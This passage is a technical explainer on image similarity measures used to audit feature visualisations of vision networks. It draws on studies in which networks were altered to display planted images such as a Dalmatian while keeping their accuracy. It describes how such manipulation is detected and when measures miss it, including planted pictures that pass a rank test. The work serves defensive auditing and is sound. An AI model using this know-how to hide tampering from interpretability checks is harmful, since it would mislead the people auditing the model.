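CLIP contains one network that turns an image into an embedding and another that turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. If $E(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, the CLIP similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$\cos(E(x),E(y))=\frac{E(x)\cdot E(y)}{\lVert E(x)\rVert\,\lVert E(y)\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their vector lengths. It is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

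Although it looks different from LPIPS, cosine similarity is also a squared distance in disguise. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two embeddings after dividing each by its length. Then

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot b=2-2\cos(a,b)$$

and so $1-\cos(a,b)$ is half the squared distance between them. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96. Their squared distance is 0.08, and half of that is 0.04, which equals 1 − 0.96. It follows that ranking images by cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking them by the distance between their unit vectors, and that $\sqrt{1-\cos}$ obeys the triangle inequality. The identity also links the two families of measure. If all LPIPS weights are 1, each position contributes exactly twice its cosine distance.

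CLIP similarity can range from −1 to 1, but two images with nothing important in common can still score 0.6. The unaltered wolf spider visualisations scored 0.53 against a photograph of a Dalmatian. In the weapon-detection network that Bareeva and colleagues altered, the visualisation of the "assault rifle" feature scored 0.60 against the target picture of a penguin before the manipulation and 0.88 after it. The manipulated visualisation showed a different penguin from the one in the target, so a high score doesn't require a copy of it.

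Label alignment uses the same formula with a sentence in place of the second image. If $T(s)$ is the embedding of sentence $s$, the score is $\cos(E(x),T(s))$. The original wolf spider visualisations scored 0.29 with their correct description and 0.53 with a photograph of a dog. This doesn't mean that they look more like a dog than a spider, because scores between images and sentences are on a lower scale than scores between two images.

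The formula also explains why the difference between two descriptions is easier to interpret than either score. Write $\hat{E}(x)$ and $\hat{T}(s)$ for the embeddings scaled to length 1. Then

$$\cos(E(x),T(s_1))-\cos(E(x),T(s_2))=\hat{E}(x)\cdot\big(\hat{T}(s_1)-\hat{T}(s_2)\big)$$

Anything the two sentence embeddings share, such as the contribution of the words "an image of", cancels in the last bracket. For the wolf spider neuron, with the Dalmatian sentence as $s_1$ and the spider sentence as $s_2$, the difference went from −0.06 before the manipulation to +0.08 after it. This increase of 0.14 is larger than the change in either score alone.

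The cancellation works best if the sentences differ only in the concept. Bareeva and colleagues used "an image of" for most of their networks, but for the vision transformer they wrote "an abstract picture of broccoli" and "an abstract picture of sea lions on beige rocks". The second sentence also mentions a background and its colour, so beige rocks without sea lions could raise its score. Label alignment doesn't measure anything the sentence leaves out, such as the animal's pose or which of many possible Dalmatians the picture shows.

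### DreamSim

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, wanted a measure that lies between LPIPS, which compares local colours and textures, and embeddings such as CLIP's, which mostly capture what kind of thing an image shows. They took three pretrained networks: CLIP, its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, and DINO, which learned from images without labels. DreamSim passes an image through all three, joins the embeddings end to end into one long vector $g(x)$, and computes

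$$\text{DreamSim}(x,y)=1-\cos(g(x),g(y))$$

Lower values mean the images are more alike. If the three parts of the vector have equal lengths, the distance is the average of the cosine distances for each part. Fu and colleagues then adjusted about 0.67% of the networks' parameters so that the distances agreed better with human choices between pairs of images.

DreamSim's developers tested what the finished measure responds to using sets of three images, in which DreamSim picks one of two candidates as closer to a reference. They removed or changed one property at a time and counted how often the choice stayed the same. Flipping the reference image left to right made the least difference. Removing colour, shading or structure changed more of the choices. Replacing the foreground object with random noise changed more choices than replacing the background did. The test compares DreamSim with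 itself, so it shows what the measure depends on but not whether people depend on the same properties.

A second analysis used 10,000 random sets of photographs with labelled objects. Colour similarity predicted DreamSim's choices better than OpenCLIP's or DINO's, but less well than LPIPS's. DreamSim also depended more than the other measures on distinct objects and less on areas such as sky and road. When Fu and colleagues used each measure to find an image's nearest neighbours, background colour often dominated the LPIPS results and the type of object dominated the OpenCLIP results. DreamSim's results resembled the query in both appearance and content.

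They also ran the comparison backwards, changing an image until its embedding matched that of a target image. Properties that the embedding doesn't determine can come out wrong in the reconstruction. Matching DreamSim's embedding recovered the target's colours and shapes better than matching DINO's or OpenCLIP's. DreamSim is therefore more trustworthy than CLIP similarity for checking whether a visualisation has the right colours.

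### What happens when the parts move

Visualisations often repeat an object's parts without arranging them into the object, as happened with the Dalmatian in the altered ResNet-50. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks responding similarly to different spatial arrangements of the same features. Whether the manipulation looks successful therefore depends largely on how sensitive the distance measure is to arrangement.

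A simplified picture has a dog's eye in the left half and spotted fur in the right half, and a second picture has the halves swapped. Almost every pixel changes, so MSE will be high, and SSIM will compare windows that no longer correspond. For LPIPS, the example uses one layer with a position for each half and three channels that detect eyes, fur and wheels. All the weights are 1.

| | Left position | Right position | Average of both positions |
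|---|---|---|---|
| Dog picture | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Halves swapped | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Wheels only | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The swapped picture and the picture of wheels each differ from the dog picture by a squared distance of 2 at every position. Both therefore have an LPIPS distance of 2 from the dog picture at this layer, even though the swapped picture still shows the parts of a dog. If we average over the positions before comparing, the dog picture has a cosine similarity of 1 with the swapped picture and 0 with the wheels.

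Real networks are less extreme. A position in a deep layer of a classifier draws on a large part of the image, so small movements may change its activations only slightly. But Ghazanfari and colleagues mention later work that added filters to LPIPS because a one-pixel shift could disturb it. CLIP's embedding keeps some information about layout and isn't a plain average over positions.

The measurements for the Dalmatian fit this account. After the manipulation, the LPIPS distance to the target was about 14% lower, while the cosine distance (1 minus the CLIP similarity) was about a third lower. Both changes were several times larger than the spread between runs, so either measure would have detected the manipulation, but CLIP responded more strongly to the recognisable parts. Layout doesn't explain everything, because the vision transformer's planted picture resembled the sea lion photograph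 mainly in composition, yet its LPIPS distance didn't fall.

A measure that does not depend on arrangement is usually better for assessing what a neuron's visualisation shows, because scattered spots and dog's eyes would mislead an auditor about a wolf spider neuron just as a well-composed portrait would. LPIPS is more useful for checking whether a visualisation reproduces a particular image.

### Choosing the network behind the measure

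LPIPS and CLIP similarity can each be computed with different networks, and the network used is called the backbone. In their 2025 evaluation, Bareeva and colleagues computed LPIPS with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For CLIP similarity and label alignment, they used ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that divides the image into squares 16 pixels wide.

AlexNet is an old and fairly weak classifier, but it is a common choice for LPIPS. PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, which describes the official software, lists AlexNet for the "best forward scores", meaning for measuring finished images, and recommends the larger VGG network for optimising an image with LPIPS as the goal. The choice of CLIP version is less settled. Among the versions Fu and colleagues tried, ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger squares than ViT-B/16 does, agreed best with their human judgements. They did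 not test feature visualisations, so ViT-B/16 is not necessarily a bad choice for those.

Each backbone has its own number of layers and channel weights, so an LPIPS of 0.3 with AlexNet isn't equivalent to 0.3 with VGG. Embeddings have a similar problem. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, a survey of similarity measures, warn that the cosine similarity of two sentences depends on the encoder, on the layer and on how one combines its outputs. The same choices arise with images. The smallest image that LPIPS accepts also depends on the backbone, according to Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, so MNIST digits, which are only 28 pixels wide, may need enlarging first.

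A backbone's training also limits which images it can compare well. AlexNet was trained on photographs of animals and everyday objects, so it is poorly suited to comparing microscope images of human tissue. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, where they visualised unmanipulated classifiers that recognise tissue types and cancers. They asked whether the synthetic images showed tissue that a pathologist would recognise, and whether a distance to real images could replace the pathologist's judgement.

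Gustav and colleagues rejected MSE and SSIM because neither captures how much human perception depends on context. They computed LPIPS with AlexNet and also rebuilt it on UNI, H-optimus-0 and Prov-GigaPath, three networks trained on pathology images. These three are transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token, so tokens replaced grid positions in the formula. The researchers had no human similarity judgements from which to learn the channel weights, so they set them all to 1. They used the published version of DreamSim, which was trained on ordinary images.

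Four pathologists then labelled the images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.75 on real tissue and 0.31 on visualisations of the classifier's output neurons. Gustav and colleagues tested the distances on a related type of synthetic image, which reproduces the average internal activations of a group of similar real images. The pathologists' agreement on the tissue types in these images was 0.58. The researchers used each distance to assign a class to every image. Choosing the class of the nearest real image worked better than combining the distances to many real images.

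The pathology backbones showed no clear advantage. On tissue types, DreamSim agreed with the pathologists better than LPIPS did, though its agreement varied more between pathologists. LPIPS with Prov-GigaPath was among the best measures for cancers, but the ranking changed with the set of cancers and the backbone. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training images, because the AlexNet version used learned weights and the pathology versions did not. Gustav and colleagues conclude that no measure could fully replace the experts, and they call for measures tuned to pathologists' judgements of similarity.

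UNI would be a risky backbone for detecting manipulation. It was also the frozen body of the classifiers under study, so LPIPS with UNI measured the images with part of the network that had produced them. This does no harm if the network has not been manipulated, but a manipulated network could distort both the visualisation and its score. An auditor who suspects that an AlexNet has been manipulated can still use LPIPS with AlexNet, provided that the measuring copy comes from a trusted source. A backbone of a different design is safer because it is less likely to share the suspect network's peculiarities.

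### The six measures side by side

The ranges below assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Range | Direction | Sensitive to | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0 to 1 | Lower means more alike | Brightness, colour and exact position of every pixel | How pixels combine into shapes; a small shift can look like a total change |
| SSIM | −1 to 1, usually above 0 | Higher means more alike | Local contrast and structure at matching places | What the image depicts; parts that have moved |
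| LPIPS | 0 upwards, can exceed 1 | Lower means more alike | Local texture, colour and shape, roughly in place | Strength of the response at a position; the same parts in a new arrangement |
| CLIP similarity | −1 to 1, often above 0.5 for unrelated images | Higher means more alike | The kind of object or scene | Exact colours and layout; which individual object appears |
| Label alignment | −1 to 1, mostly 0.2 to 0.3 in the experiments above | Higher means a better match | The concepts that the sentence names | Everything the sentence leaves out |
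| DreamSim | 0 to 2 | Lower means more alike | Foreground objects, colour, shading and structure | Left-right orientation; much of the background |

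## Running the measurement and setting a baseline

Bareeva and colleagues report that in an unaltered ResNet-50, visualisations of the "tench" neuron (a tench is a freshwater fish) differ from one another by an average MSE of about 0.18, but from a photograph of a Dalmatian by only 0.13. A lower MSE therefore doesn't always mean that two images look more alike. None of the six measures has a fixed value that separates faithful visualisations from manipulated ones, so a checker has to find out what each distance would be without manipulation.

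### Collecting the images

Before making any images, the checker fixes the settings of the gradient ascent: the distribution of the starting noise, the step size, the number of steps and the restrictions on the search. In their 2025 version, Bareeva and colleagues used from 100 steps for a small CIFAR-10 network to 3,000 for a large CLIP network. These settings, the image size, the backbone and the wording of any description have to stay the same for both copies of a network.

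The checker then runs the ascent from many random starts. Bareeva and colleagues made 100 visualisations per network, except for the large CLIP network, where computing time limited them to 30. Keeping every run, including the ugly ones, is important because picking only the clearest pictures makes the runs look more consistent than they are.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the change you want to detect. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of the average is 0.02/√100 = 0.002 for 100 runs and about 0.004 for 30 runs. Either is precise enough to detect a change of 0.1.

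The 10,000 distances behind D2O (the distance to the original network's visualisations) are not independent, because they come from only 200 images and one odd run affects 100 distances. A fairer way to estimate the error is to leave out one run at a time, along with all its distances, and see how much the average changes. This takes little computation, because the checker can store the backbone's output for each image and reuse it.

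### Separating a shift from scatter

D2O is high if the altered network's visualisations have moved away from the original's. It is also high if runs on either network vary a lot among themselves, even without such a shift. Because LPIPS is a squared distance, we can separate these two effects exactly.

Let $a_i=\phi(v_i)$ be the point that LPIPS assigns to the altered network's visualisation from run $i$, and let $b_j=\phi(u_j)$ be the point for the original network's run $j$. Write $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the averages of the two sets of points. Then

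$$a_i-b_j=(a_i-\bar a)+(\bar a-\bar b)-(b_j-\bar b)$$

Now square both sides and average over all pairs of runs. The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average themselves average to zero, which leaves

$$\text{D2O}=\lVert\bar a-\bar b\rVert^2+S_a+S_b$$

Here $S_a$ is the average squared distance between the altered network's points and their own mean, and $S_b$ is the same for the original network. If we compare the altered set with itself, the gap between the means is zero and the spread counts twice. The average pairwise distance within the set, its self-distance, is therefore $W_a=2S_a$, and likewise $W_b=2S_b$. Rearranging gives the correction:

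$$\lVert\bar a-\bar b\rVert^2=\text{D2O}-\tfrac12(W_a+W_b)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D2O is 0.25 and that runs differ from one another by an average of 0.20 on the altered network and 0.10 on the original. The squared gap is 0.25 − ½(0.20 + 0.10) = 0.10. If the average is instead 0.24 on each network, the squared gap is only 0.01, so the same D2O can occur with almost no shift.

Comparing a small set with itself underestimates the distance between runs, because each image is also paired with itself, at distance zero. With 100 runs these zeros hardly matter, but with five they make up a fifth of all pairs. Suppose nothing has changed and any two runs, from either network, typically differ by 0.20. With five runs per network, including the zeros would lower the self-distance to 0.16, and the formula would give a gap of 0.04 that doesn't exist. Leaving out the self-pairs removes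 this bias. The estimated gap can then be slightly negative, which means that the checker found no shift.

The correction also works for MSE, DreamSim and 1 minus the CLIP similarity. It doesn't work for SSIM, or for LPIPS if you take the square roots before averaging.

Self-distances would also help show how well the defence restored the "cat" picture in the small CIFAR-10 network, where D2O fell to 0.0730. The recovery was complete if two runs on the original network typically differ by 0.07, but only partial if they typically differ by 0.02.

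A target image is a single point with no spread, so the only correction to D2T is to subtract half the self-distance of the visualisations. Scatter between runs explains why the tench visualisations are further from one another (0.18) than from the Dalmatian (0.13), since a distance between two visualisations includes scatter from both. Of the 0.13, about ½ × 0.18 = 0.09 is scatter, and only 0.04 is the gap between the average tench visualisation and the Dalmatian. This calculation is rough, because the 0.18 comes from comparing one visualisation with 100 others rather than from all pairs. Scatter affects CLIP much less. The tench visualisations have a CLIP similarity of about 0.89 to one another and 0.55 to the Dalmatian, so scatter accounts for roughly 0.055 of a cosine distance of 0.45.

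It follows that D2T can fall without the pictures moving towards the target, simply because the runs have become more alike.

The correction only compares averages, so it misses any change that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose $\phi$ gives each image a single number, all the original's runs land on 0, and half the altered network's runs land on −1 and half on +1. D2O is 1. The original's self-distance is 0 and the altered network's is 2, so the formula gives a gap of 1 − ½(0 + 2) = 0, even though no altered picture matches an original one. A checker can catch this by looking at the two self-distances separately, or by taking the square root of every distance before doing the subtraction. In the example, taking square roots gives 1 − ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. Statisticians call twice this quantity the energy distance, and for complete distributions it is zero only if the two are identical.

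### How large a planted change is

Bareeva and colleagues planted the Dalmatian in ten other ResNet-50 neurons, one at a time, to show that they hadn't picked one that was easy to manipulate. AUROC stayed at 0.99 or 1.00 for all ten, so the neurons still recognised their classes. The table shows how close the visualisations were to the target before and after manipulation. It gives the average and standard deviation over 100 runs for "tench", and the range of the averages for all ten neurons.

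| | "Tench" before | "Tench" after | All ten before | All ten after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| LPIPS | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.69 to 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| MSE | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For CLIP similarity and LPIPS, the ranges before and after manipulation don't overlap. The tench's CLIP similarity rose by about six standard deviations, and its LPIPS fell by even more. MSE barely changed, and for three of the ten neurons it was the same to two decimal places. With 100 runs, a drop of 0.01 in MSE may be statistically significant, since the standard error is only about 0.001, but it wouldn't be useful because unaltered neurons already differ from one another by as much.

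The standard deviations here measure only how much the result changes when one runs the ascent again on the same neuron in the same network. For "tench", the rise in CLIP similarity was 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.003 from the random starts. That standard error doesn't cover differences between neurons, whose rises ranged from 0.11 for "hen" to 0.19 for "great white shark". Calculated from the ten published averages, the mean rise is 0.15, with a standard error over neurons of about 0.01, which more runs per neuron would hardly reduce.

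Even the larger figure only covers neurons like these ten, seven of which detect fish and three birds. A neuron for another breed of dog would presumably start much closer to the Dalmatian. All ten alterations also began from the same trained ResNet-50 and used the same target, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the effect varies between networks or targets. The 1,000 altered visualisations count as only ten observations when the question is about neurons, and one when it is about networks.

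A checker with limited computing time therefore often does better to measure more neurons with fewer runs each. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, faced a similar choice when they measured how well people understand the units of vision models. They started with full data on 80 neurons and simulated smaller studies. When they used only 30 of the neurons, with all the data on each, the average had a standard deviation of 0.014. When they kept all 80 but used one image and three trials for each, the standard deviation was 0.028. With 60 neurons it fell to 0.006, partly because those 60 were most of the 80 that served as the reference. They also argue, independently of these figures, that repeated trials improve the estimates for neurons already in the sample, but only new neurons make the sample more representative.

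### Baselines from other neurons

In the wolf spider experiment by Bareeva and colleagues, these ten neurons were the controls, and only "hammerhead" changed much. Its average CLIP similarity to a reference visualisation fell from 0.95 to 0.82 and the standard deviation rose from 0.01 to 0.09, while the other nine averages stayed between 0.89 and 0.96. MSE did not reflect the change in "hammerhead", moving only from 0.17 to 0.16.

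The "hammerhead" result has two possible interpretations because the paper is inconsistent about which network produced the reference visualisation. According to the text, it was the altered network, but the reference is labelled an original visualisation in the results table's heading. If the reference came from the original network, the altered network's hammerhead pictures have on average moved away from the original ones. If it came from the altered network, it resembled the original network's pictures more than others from its own network. The altered network's pictures would then have become scattered, and the reference would be one that had stayed close to the original pictures. Comparing all pairs of pictures within and between the two networks' sets would show which interpretation is correct.

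Either way, an auditor who had the original network and saw this drop would probably suspect that someone had tampered with "hammerhead". Its visualisations had changed, although nobody had targeted that neuron. One control in ten moved by 0.13, so a drop of that size in a single neuron is weak evidence that it was the intended target. Measuring several dozen controls would show how common such side effects are.

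Controls and self-distances show what little or no change looks like. It is also useful to know what a complete change looks like, which the checker can find by measuring distances between visualisations of different neurons in the original network. Following the way Geirhos and colleagues scaled their similarities, one can then place D2O between the two:

$$\frac{\text{D2O}-W_b}{B-W_b}$$

Here $W_b$ is the original's self-distance and $B$ is the average distance between visualisations of unrelated neurons. In the first invented example, D2O was 0.25 and $W_b$ was 0.10. If $B$ is 0.40, the result is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.40 − 0.10) = 0.5, so the visualisations have moved halfway from the usual difference between runs to the difference between unrelated neurons.

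Label alignment needs the same kind of baseline. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe what a unit responds to, then used CLIP to compare each description with the parts of photographs that activated the unit most. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images for a different unit averaged 0.19. A score of 0.26 was therefore clearly above chance, though it looks poor on a scale that goes up to 1. The equivalent baseline for visualisations comes from scoring each one against the descriptions of other neurons.

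Even a baseline that seems obvious should be measured. In a common test of interpretability, people see photographs that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Guessing should give 50%. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating photographs let them rule out one of the options. An earlier study had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%, but relative to these baselines ViT-B/32 does better. Similarly, a baseline for distances between visualisations may not transfer from one network, layer or backbone to another.

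### A rank test without the original network

An auditor with only the suspect network can still check whether a visualisation is closer to the target neuron's natural top images than to those of other neurons.

The nearest published method is in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, where Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automate the test with two new photographs by replacing the participants with DreamSim. DreamSim measures how similar each new photograph is to the images illustrating strong activation and to those illustrating weak activation. They use these similarities to calculate the probability of a correct choice, then average it over 20 tasks per unit. The illustrations can be photographs or feature visualisations. If producing them involves chance, Zimmermann and colleagues advise averaging over several sets. Their score describes one unit at a time, so a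 low score could mean that the visualisation is misleading or just that the unit is hard to illustrate.

The test below is a construction that borrows from this method and adds a comparison between neurons. It has no established error rates.

1. Choose the suspect neuron and, say, 99 others at random from the same layer.
2. For each neuron, find the nine photographs that activate it most in a collection of the auditor's own choosing.
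3. Make several visualisations of each neuron with the same settings.
4. Compute the average similarity between every neuron's visualisations and every neuron's photographs. This gives a table with one row per visualised neuron and one column per set of photographs.
5. Subtract each column's average from the entries in that column.
6. In each row, rank the columns from most to least similar and note where the neuron's own photographs come.

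The fifth step is needed because some photographs resemble almost any synthetic image. Visualisations are full of repeated texture, so photographs of carpets may look similar to all of them. The invented similarities below show the problem for three neurons.

| Visualisation of | Spider photographs | Broccoli photographs | Carpet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider neuron | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
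| Broccoli neuron | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Carpet neuron | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Column average | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Before the subtraction, all three visualisations are closest to the carpets, so the spider and broccoli neurons seem to have the wrong picture. After it, the spider row becomes 0.08, −0.04 and −0.05, with the spider's own photographs scoring highest. In the other two rows, each neuron's own photographs also score highest.

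If a visualisation had nothing to do with its neuron, the neuron's own photographs would be about equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so they would come first about 1% of the time and in the top five about 5% of the time. A high rank is therefore good evidence that the picture and the photographs share something, but a low rank is harder to interpret because a genuine visualisation can also look unlike its neuron's photographs. The ranks of the other 99 neurons provide a baseline. If 95 of them have their own photographs in the top five and the suspect neuron's come sixtieth, the difference needs explaining. If the others typically come thirtieth, the test can't distinguish genuine visualisations from planted ones in this layer.

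The auditor can also learn what someone planted from the column that ranks first. If the test works as intended, the altered wolf spider visualisation should be closest to the photographs for the Dalmatian neuron.

Averaging over the nine photographs can give too low a score to a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, such as cars and cats. If its visualisation shows only the cats, the photographs of cars lower the average. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses the single most similar photograph instead. The photographs of cars then no longer lower the score, but one unusual photograph can determine it. The paper also computes the average similarity among a neuron's top photographs. A low value means that the photographs have little in common, so the neuron's rank deserves less weight.

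DreamSim is probably a better choice than LPIPS for this test. Zimmermann and colleagues found that scores for individual units correlated with human participants' scores at 0.80 using DreamSim and about 0.5 using LPIPS. Noise in the human scores limited the correlation any measure could reach to about 0.82. Klindt and colleagues, who had automated the same task with LPIPS, matched people's choices best in the early layers of a ResNet-50, but their agreement score there was only 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Both comparisons illustrated units with photographs rather than feature visualisations. For feature visualisations, Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95, but only for averages over whole models, which is weaker support for judging a single neuron.

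Many neurons in a hidden layer may detect nearly the same thing. If a dozen of them respond to fur, the right photographs may rank tenth even in a network that nobody has manipulated. The auditor can reduce this problem by leaving out comparison neurons that share top photographs with the neuron being tested. The test also requires most of the layer to be intact. If someone has given every neuron the same visualisation, all the rows are nearly identical, and subtracting the column averages leaves only noise. The ranks would then be scattered for the whole layer, and no single neuron would stand out.

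Geirhos and colleagues describe their comparison with natural images as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation, and the same applies here. A planted picture of a different kind of spider could easily pass the test for the wolf spider neuron. A planted picture would also pass if the manipulator had changed the neuron's top photographs to match it.

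## When the distances disagree or mislead

In three networks that Bareeva and colleagues altered, the planted content is visible in the new visualisations, but no image distance detects it in all three. The table compares the visualisations with the target before and after each alteration. The MNIST figures come from the January 2024 preprint, which didn't use CLIP, and the rest come from the 2025 version.

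| | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP similarity | Alignment with target description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST "zero", target a cross | 0.138 → 0.030 | 0.037 → 0.723 | 0.148 → 0.162 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 "wolf spider", target a Dalmatian | 0.12 → 0.12 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.23 → 0.31 |
| Vision transformer "broccoli", target sea lions | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.29 |

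Bareeva and colleagues explain some of these results, but they don't test why the scores diverge. Unless a source is named, the causes suggested below are inferences from the formulas and from other results in the same papers.

### A near copy that LPIPS misses

On MNIST, the altered picture became a close copy of the cross. MSE fell by more than three quarters and SSIM rose steeply, but LPIPS also rose slightly, by 0.014. That is about the same as the standard deviation between runs before the alteration (0.013) and well below the standard deviation after it (0.038), so the rise is better read as LPIPS failing to detect the change than as evidence of a worse match.

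The preprint reports ten altered versions of this network. The one with the worst LPIPS, 0.311, had a better MSE and SSIM than the original network (0.099 and 0.322). By LPIPS, that version's pictures were much further from the cross than the original zero was.

The likely cause is the black background that fills most of an MNIST image. Since LPIPS ignores the strength of the response at a position, faint speckle in the background can count as much as a bright stroke. By contrast, speckle that changes each pixel by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the MSE. AlexNet also learned from photographs, which rarely contain large areas of pure black.

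A checker can test this explanation by adding faint speckle to a clean copy of the cross and measuring its LPIPS distance from the original. If the result is near 0.15, LPIPS doesn't distinguish a speckled cross from a zero. MSE and SSIM are then better measures here, because the planted cross is in the same position as the target.

### Moved parts and unchanged pixel scores

With the wolf spider neuron, the measures fail the other way round. CLIP similarity and LPIPS detect the Dalmatian, while MSE and SSIM don't. The dog's parts are in the wrong places, and a little algebra shows why this leaves MSE unchanged. Using means, variances and the covariance over the whole image, we can write

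$$\text{MSE}(x,y)=(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2+\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\sigma_{xy}$$

Only the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ depends on whether light and dark areas coincide. If they don't, the covariance is close to zero, and MSE depends only on brightness and contrast. A picture of spider texture and a picture of scattered Dalmatian spots then get the same MSE if they have the same brightness and contrast. SSIM was about 0.05 both before and after the alteration, which suggests that the covariance was near zero in most windows.

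The remedy is to use CLIP similarity or label alignment instead. Comparing the visualisation with shifted copies of the target would make MSE more reliable only if every part of the dog had moved in the same direction by the same amount.

LPIPS and CLIP similarity can also rank two manipulations differently. A more heavily altered ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 71.52%, produced a picture that was closer to the target than the main experiment's by CLIP similarity (0.72) but further from it by LPIPS (0.63). Experimenters should therefore choose the measure before they see the results, so that they cannot pick the more favourable one afterwards.

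### The right subject in a different picture

For the vision transformer, only label alignment changed much. Alignment with the sea lion description rose by 0.06, about three times the standard deviation between runs, while alignment with the broccoli description fell from 0.28 to 0.25.

Bareeva and colleagues suggest that because vision models tend to give similar images similar internal activations, an altered network may reproduce what a group of similar images has in common instead of one exact photograph. The result can then show the right animals and setting without matching the target closely. This would explain why LPIPS stayed the same, but it doesn't fully explain CLIP similarity, which is less sensitive to layout. CLIP's embedding may also reflect the difference between a synthetic image and a photograph, which the description allowed for by beginning with "an abstract picture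 of".

The researchers also visualised the same altered neuron with MACO, another visualisation method. Its pictures looked like tiled versions of the target and also matched the sea lion description better than the broccoli one. A tiled picture would do badly in any position-by-position comparison with a single photograph. Comparing the visualisation with several dozen photographs of sea lions would be fairer, because no single photograph's layout or lighting would decide the score.

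Descriptions also fail in their own ways. For example, label alignment missed the word "FAKE" planted in the small CIFAR-10 network. Results from other altered versions of that network suggest that the word was not legible enough.

| SSIM to target | LPIPS to target | CLIP similarity to target | Alignment with "an image of the word fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
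| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

Label alignment rose only in the version whose SSIM passed about 0.5. The standard deviation between runs was 0.04 in that version and 0.01 or less in the others, so perhaps only some runs produced a readable word. A checker could not have predicted the rise from LPIPS, which was almost as low in the version with an SSIM of 0.19. Before relying on a description, a checker who has the target should score the target against it. If the clean target scores no higher than the unaltered visualisations, the description is no use as a test.

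### Good scores from ruined networks

Of all the versions of the vision transformer tested, the one with the best pixel scores (lowest MSE and highest SSIM) no longer worked. Its accuracy was 0.10%, the rate expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its "broccoli" neuron's AUROC was 0.50, also chance level. The table gives the values before and after the alteration for this network and three other badly damaged ones.

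| | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 76.97 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.51 → 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 → 0.21 | 1.00 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.89 → 0.60 | 0.99 → 0.63 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.59 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
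| Small CIFAR-10 network | 86.33 → 9.50 | 0.97 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.74 → 0.80 |

In the vision transformer and ResNet-50, the pixel scores improved while LPIPS got worse and CLIP similarity barely moved. A loss of contrast would produce this pattern. Suppose the target has a variance of 0.04, and a visualisation has the same mean and variance but is uncorrelated with it. The MSE is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the visualisation fades until its variance is 0.01, the MSE falls to 0.05, although the picture is no more like the target. These variances are invented, but they reproduce the transformer's change exactly. SSIM would also rise if the target has smooth areas, because smooth windows match them better than busy ones do.

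A flat grey image is a simple control. If its brightness equals the target's average, its MSE equals the target's variance. If a visualisation's MSE is no lower than that, its MSE is no evidence that it matches the target, however small the number. The grey image's SSIM also shows how much of an SSIM score can come from smoothness alone.

LPIPS has this problem too. In the damaged ResNet-18 it improved from 0.59 to 0.50, while the other three measures were unchanged or worse. In the small CIFAR-10 network, all four measures improved. There the picture may really have become more like the target, but the neuron hardly distinguished cats from other things any more, so the planted picture was no longer hiding a cat detector. Anyone reporting distances should therefore also report accuracy and AUROC, and should rule out broken networks before looking for the best match.

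### CLIP's compressed scale

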